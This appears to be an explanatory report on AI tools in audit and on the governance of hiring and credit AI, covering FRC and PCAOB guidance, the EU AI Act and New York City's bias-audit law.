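Strict rules can stop auditors from sharing useful findings with the company. The auditor may be the only outsider who sees the company's whole ledger, and a small company may not be able to afford a similar tool. If the auditor knows that £3 million is overdue, it would be perverse to keep this from the people who could collect it. Investors also benefit if the company collects its debts and improves its controls. Mark Babington of the FRC accepts that AI can improve the insights auditors give to companies, but insists that independence must remain "at the heart of audits".

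In its 2025 publication on AI in audit, the FRC argued that higher audit quality leads investors to trust company reporting more, which reduces the extra return they demand for risk. A company that borrows £200 million would save £200,000 a year if its interest rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point. This is a good argument for using AI in audits, but a much weaker one for letting auditors sell AI to the companies they audit, because the saving depends on investors trusting the auditor.

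In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed US companies and found no significant link between fees for other services and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. This is evidence against the assumption that such fees usually keep auditors silent. The finding is less relevant to AI subscriptions, because a tool can create a self-review problem even if the auditor is honest.

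The strongest practical objection to buying AI tools from accounting firms is that it can limit a company's choice of auditor. The largest listed companies mostly choose among the Big Four. If a company buys AI systems that affect its accounts from two of them and a third is its current auditor, only one is free to replace that auditor. Companies should therefore consider which firms could audit them next before they buy a tool from an accounting firm. They can get most of the benefits without such a purchase, because auditors can share what the audit finds and other suppliers can provide the daily monitoring.

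### Audit fees and the temptation to do less

AI can also threaten independence when the auditor sells the client only the audit. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national firms, had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI. According to the newspaper's sources, KPMG threatened to change auditors unless it got a significant fee reduction. The fee fell about 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025. The fees do not show whether Grant Thornton did less work, but KPMG's own clients can now argue that KPMG should pass on its savings from AI too.

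A lower fee is acceptable if the audit really costs less, but the company and the auditor risk overestimating the saving. The FRC notes in its guidance on generative AI and agents that the technology may cost more to develop and run than it returns.

Suppose the wholesaler's audit takes 3,000 hours at £100 an hour, and a tool does work that used to take 600 hours. The wholesaler asks for a 20% fee cut, worth £60,000. But staff need 250 hours to check the tool's output, and the tool costs £20,000 for this audit, so the firm saves only £15,000. If it agrees to the full cut and wants to keep its profit, it has to save another £45,000, or 450 hours of work. The checking is an obvious place to cut hours, because a rushed review is hard to spot in the audit file.

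Under the Code, a fee too low for a proper audit can create a self-interest threat, and a client's threat to replace its auditor can create an intimidation threat. In *Fee Pressure and Audit Quality*, which predates generative AI, Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li (2014) found that US companies whose auditors faced more fee pressure in 2008, during the financial crisis, were more likely to have misstated accounts. The companies may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the concern that auditors do less work when they are paid less.

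Audit firms can save money with AI and still do good audits. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, found that US audit firms that invested more in AI had fewer clients that later had to correct their accounts, and charged slightly lower fees. However, most of the tools predated today's language models, and firms that invest in AI may be better run in general.

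An audit committee that wants a lower fee should agree on the work before the price. It can ask which procedures the tool has replaced, how many hours the firm has budgeted for checking the output and what the firm would cut if the fee fell further. If the firm cannot say how many hours it has saved, the committee has no good reason to think a lower fee would buy the same audit.

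## Governance practices and whether they work

An audit committee can ask how many hours a firm has budgeted for checking AI output, but it cannot test the firm's tools itself. It depends on the firm's governance, meaning the rules and routines for approving tools, controlling their use and checking whether they work. Job and loan applicants also depend on the governance of employers and lenders, often without knowing that these organisations use AI tools. There is now some evidence on whether organisations follow such rules, but much less on whether the rules prevent mistakes.

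### One tool from design to recertification

The FRC's 2026 guidance on generative AI and agents uses the example of an imaginary audit firm that builds a tool to summarise board minutes. Auditors read a company's minutes to learn where its accounts might be wrong, and the tool points them to the most relevant passages. The firm addresses the risks of deficient output, misuse and faulty methodology at different stages of the tool's life.

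Design mainly reduces the risk of deficient output. The tool summarises each meeting separately, then looks for themes across the whole period and combines the results. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's board remarks in March, June and September that a hotel chain has paid a little late. A summary of any one meeting could reasonably leave this out, but the three remarks together suggest that the chain is in trouble.

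Specialists at the firm write the prompts, which tell the model to include a matter if it is unsure whether the matter is relevant. Auditors have to use these prompts but can consult a central team if they want to change one. This makes the tool less flexible, but the firm can test the same prompts its auditors will use.

A firm certifies a tool by confirming that it works as intended. The FRC assumes that firms certify a tool for a stated use, so approval to summarise minutes would not cover searching contracts for leases. The imaginary firm tests its tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors. It does not demand perfect accuracy, because its auditors must also read the minutes themselves.

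Suppose a year's minutes contain 20 matters relevant to the audit, and the tool's summary omits one on average. An auditor who reads all the minutes and notices 80% of the omissions will miss about one every five audits. An auditor who reads only the passages the summary cites won't notice any of them. If teams start skimming, the certificate no longer means much, even though the software hasn't changed.

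Training reduces the risk of misuse and helps reviewers find deficient output. Auditors learn which faults appeared in testing and that the tool's output sounds confident even when it is wrong. They also learn that a summary of the minutes does not cover everything that happened at the company, because a board cannot discuss a fraud it does not know about.

Control points are places where an AI agent must stop so that a person can check its work or decide what it does next. The minutes tool has none, because it follows a fixed sequence and an auditor reviews the result. The FRC's other example, a tool that selects risky contracts for testing, refers a clause to an auditor when it has low confidence in how to classify it. This does not catch clauses that the model classifies wrongly with high confidence. A firm could add control points that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as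 a check of every contract worth more than £500,000.

The FRC suggests that someone who understands the company review the minutes tool's output, looking more closely at anything that conflicts with this understanding or affects the risk assessment. This is a good way to find distortions and inventions, but it does little to reveal omissions.

After release, the firm can monitor the tool for patterns of failure and for its effect on audit quality. It may recertify the tool if a component changes, auditors want to use it for a materially different purpose, problems appear, standards change or enough time has passed. The FRC does not list auditors reading the minutes less carefully as a reason to recertify, although this could make the certification as unreliable as a new model could. The firm would have to test its reviewers as well as the software to detect this.

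The FRC's imaginary firm considers the risk of a non-compliant methodology fairly low, because the tool only adds to a procedure that auditors already had to perform. The firm rejected a more complex system that might have let auditors stop reading the minutes, because it was unsure that current models could produce consistently good summaries.

### What firms record

The FRC's June 2025 guidance divides the records on an AI tool between the firm's central files and the file for each audit. The table shows the main items for tools that perform audit procedures.

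| Subject | Central record | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and when teams may use it | A brief description, and why the tool suited this audit |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version used, unless the software blocks all but the latest approved one |
| Data | Where training and test data came from, and why the firm may use it | What the team entered, and how it ensured that the data was complete and accurate |
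| Reliability | The main steps in certification, including tests | Evidence of approval, unless the firm approved the tool for every audit |
| Results | Guidance on interpreting the output | How the output affected the team's conclusions or further work |

The FRC (2025) says its guidance is not prescriptive and adds no new requirements. The guidance keeps the audit file fairly short because the FRC thinks excessive paperwork takes up time that could be better used.

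The version number may be the most valuable item. If a vendor's update made a model misread leases, the firm could use version numbers to find every audit that relied on the faulty version. Some vendors update their tools continuously without numbering the versions, in which case the FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. For example, the firm could run the same test cases every week.

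The guidance is weaker on tools that help auditors without performing a procedure, such as those that write first drafts of workpapers. The team may not have to mention these tools in the audit file if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without knowing about them. But an error in a draft can remain in the final workpaper. An investigator who did not know that AI wrote the draft might blame the junior auditor and never check whether the same tool had made the same error elsewhere.

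Another example in the guidance shows how governance can improve audit work. A tool flags journal entries at a listed retailer because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description. The auditors find that the amounts are correct. The firm's methodology also requires them to understand why it was reasonable for the tool to flag these entries, so they look at the entries with the same description that seemed normal. They find that these other entries record genuine transactions but have the wrong descriptions.

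### What the FRC found at the six largest firms

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify automated tools, using evidence mostly from 2024. Deloitte was already using an AI tool like the one in the FRC's example to review board minutes, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025).

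All six firms tested tools before releasing them, but some had no written policy for certification. At some firms, some older tools had never gone through the formal process. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification documents, while others said they explained the limitations in training and guidance.

Firms generally relied on the person responsible for a tool to notice when it needed recertification. One firm required recertification at least every three years, even if nothing had changed. This is a useful safeguard for a spreadsheet routine, but three years is far too long for a tool that depends on a language model.

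None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets, which could do harm if they encourage teams to use a tool on audits it does not suit.

The FRC encouraged the firms to develop measures of quality, and its 2026 guidance lists effects on audit quality as worth monitoring. Firms may have improved since 2024, when they used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots and were still planning how to adapt certification to the risks of AI.

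The effect of a tool on audit quality is hard to measure from inspections. If a tool reduced the share of deficient audits from 8% to 5%, a firm would need inspection results for about 1,060 audits that used the tool and as many that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The US figures for 2025 covered only 780 audits across all inspected firms.

A firm could instead plant one important matter in each of 500 sets of minutes and have auditors read half with the tool and half without. If they found 85% of the planted matters with the tool and 75% without, the firm could be 95% confident that the true gain was between about 3 and 17 percentage points. At two hours a set, the experiment would take 1,000 hours, which a firm with thousands of auditors could spare. It is therefore hard for the firms to excuse their failure to measure quality by saying it is too difficult.

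### American standards and guidance

In 2024 the PCAOB changed its binding standards to cover some uses of technology, amending those on audit evidence and on responding to the risk of misstatement. The changes clarify what counts as a test of details and emphasise controls over information technology, according to the Federal Register (2024).

They also specify how auditors should evaluate electronic information that a company received from an outside source and then gave to the auditor. For example, the wholesaler's finance director might send the auditor a file of bank transactions. The bank produced the data, but the director could have altered it before sending it. If so, even a correct analysis by an AI tool will give the auditor false assurance.

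Erica Williams said in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* that the amendments also address the risk that auditors avoid useful technology because they are unsure whether the standards allow it. Besides restraining the use of bad tools, clear rules can therefore lead auditors to use good ones more.

The PCAOB says the amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose year starts in January, the first such audit will finish in early 2027, so inspection results cannot yet show whether the changes work.

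In June 2026 the PCAOB (2026) asked for public comment on its standard-setting and research agendas for the first time. Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* that the request described data and technology, including AI, as a "critical emerging issue".

In their replies, all of the Big Four preferred guidance to new AI standards for now, although Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* quotes PwC as saying that AI should be the board's "foremost priority". EY warned that premature rules could hinder innovation, and Deloitte wanted guidance first and any changes to the standards later.

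The firms benefit from this outcome because guidance explains their existing duties without adding any that inspectors could enforce. They also have a point about timing, since a standard that prescribed how to supervise the chatbots of 2024 would already be out of date. AI agents have entered audit platforms since then, and auditors will not complete the first full-year audits under the 2024 amendments until 2027.

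A rule about results would last longer. When a firm replaces a procedure with a tool, the PCAOB could require the firm to estimate how many misstatements the procedure and the tool each miss. The rule would not have to mention language models, and firms could choose their own methods as long as inspectors could check the estimate.

For now, the PCAOB's plans are close to what the firms asked for. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists technology as a research project. The regulator also plans staff guidance on companies' and auditors' use of "super intelligence", apparently its new term for AI, but gives no date. The board's new leaders kept only the technology project from the 2025 agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

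The AICPA, which sets standards for audits of private US companies, has also relied on guidance. Its October practice aid on AI does not bind auditors. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the board is considering whether auditors need guidance on generative AI and agents.

### Legal duties for hiring and credit tools

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, which include most tools that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

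Under the Act as passed, a supplier must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer or lender must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. A lender must assess the effects on people's rights before it first uses a credit-scoring system. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

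The Act exempts some tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, for example by predicting how well someone will do a job. A company that uses AI to rank CVs would therefore struggle to avoid the rules by saying that a recruiter makes the final decision. However, suppliers of hiring and credit systems can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

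Legal duties on companies that use AI can be unstable, as in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions, including those about jobs and loans. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' effects and offer people an appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators later moved the start date from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text may not match what the state requires.

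Other states have passed narrower rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required notice of AI use in employment decisions and prohibited discriminatory uses, according to the National Law Review (2026).

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on general duties, such as delivering good outcomes for retail customers, and on making senior managers accountable for their areas. These duties apply whether a lender uses an AI agent or a human loan officer. But lenders must decide for themselves how much testing is enough, much as accountants do under their ethical code.

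### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 100 of 1,000 men and 78 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.78. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not forbid them from using a tool with a low ratio.

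*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audits and notices. In late 2023, 155 students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices, including two audits that employers supplied later. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices directly to applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.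 The researchers call this "null compliance".

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The law protected that employer's New York applicants from any harm the tools might cause, but it produced no information about whether the tools were biased.

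The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry had said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Some auditors said clients had paid for audits and then decided not to publish them. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and the city will probably not detect the violation.

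The students looked for employers that hire Cornell graduates, and did so within months of the law taking effect, so the results may not represent the whole city or later years. But a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, covering the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, suggests that the problems continued. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law.

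The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The comparison excluded employers that published nothing, although they are the most likely to have ignored the law.

DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, expects stricter enforcement, but the department's response to the state audit gives reasons for doubt. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department is unlikely to find such evidence if it relies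 on complaints from applicants who do not know that a tool rejected them.

### Box-ticking and better checks

Critics of AI governance say that much of it is box-ticking, and the evidence partly supports them, because an organisation can follow the rules without anyone learning whether it makes fewer mistakes. The largest UK audit firms certified their tools without measuring whether audits improved. In New York, an employer could publish a very low impact ratio and still comply fully with Local Law 144, or avoid the law by giving the same tool slightly less weight in its decisions.

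Even routine records can be useful later. For example, version numbers can help after a faulty update. New York's results are weak evidence against outside audits in general, because employers there choose and pay their auditors, and the city seldom checks the audits.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects the accuracy of their reports. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a reform that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

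New York could copy much of this by assigning auditors, rechecking a sample of their work and keeping a public register of results. It would also need to define the law's scope so that employers cannot decide whether it applies to them. Bias is harder to audit than smoke because measures of fairness conflict, so the city would have to specify which measure to use and what an employer must do after a bad result.

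Outside audits examine a tool's overall performance but do not help someone the tool has already wrongly rejected. That person needs to be able to appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions.

US health insurance shows both the value and the limits of appeals. When private Medicare insurers refused to approve treatment in advance in 2023, people appealed only about 12% of the refusals, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that people appealed. Not all of these decisions involved AI, and people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal. Still, insurers might have reversed many of the other refusals if people had appealed them. An organisation should therefore use successful appeals to find similar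 cases that nobody appealed. If 40 of 45 successful appeals against a lender's decisions involve the same error in its payment records, the lender should recheck every application it refused on the basis of those records.

Incident reporting applies the same idea across organisations. Suppose a tool fails in 2% of audits, and 40 firms each use it on 25 audits a year. The average firm will see one failure every two years and may dismiss it as bad luck. Together the firms will see about 20 a year, enough to look for a common cause. The Post Office scandal shows what can happen without shared records, since many sub-postmasters were told that nobody else had problems with Horizon.

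The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Audit tools are not on its high-risk list, and the FRC's guidance on monitoring covers each firm's use of its own tools. Firms may resist wider reporting because the reports could be used against them, which is also why employers in New York withheld their audits.

US aviation reduces pilots' fear of reporting their own mistakes by letting them report confidentially to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator also generally does not punish unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The FRC could offer audit firms similar protection for prompt reports of AI failures. The protection should cover only penalties for the reported mistake, not keep it secret, because the company whose audit was affected and the investors who relied on it would still need to know.
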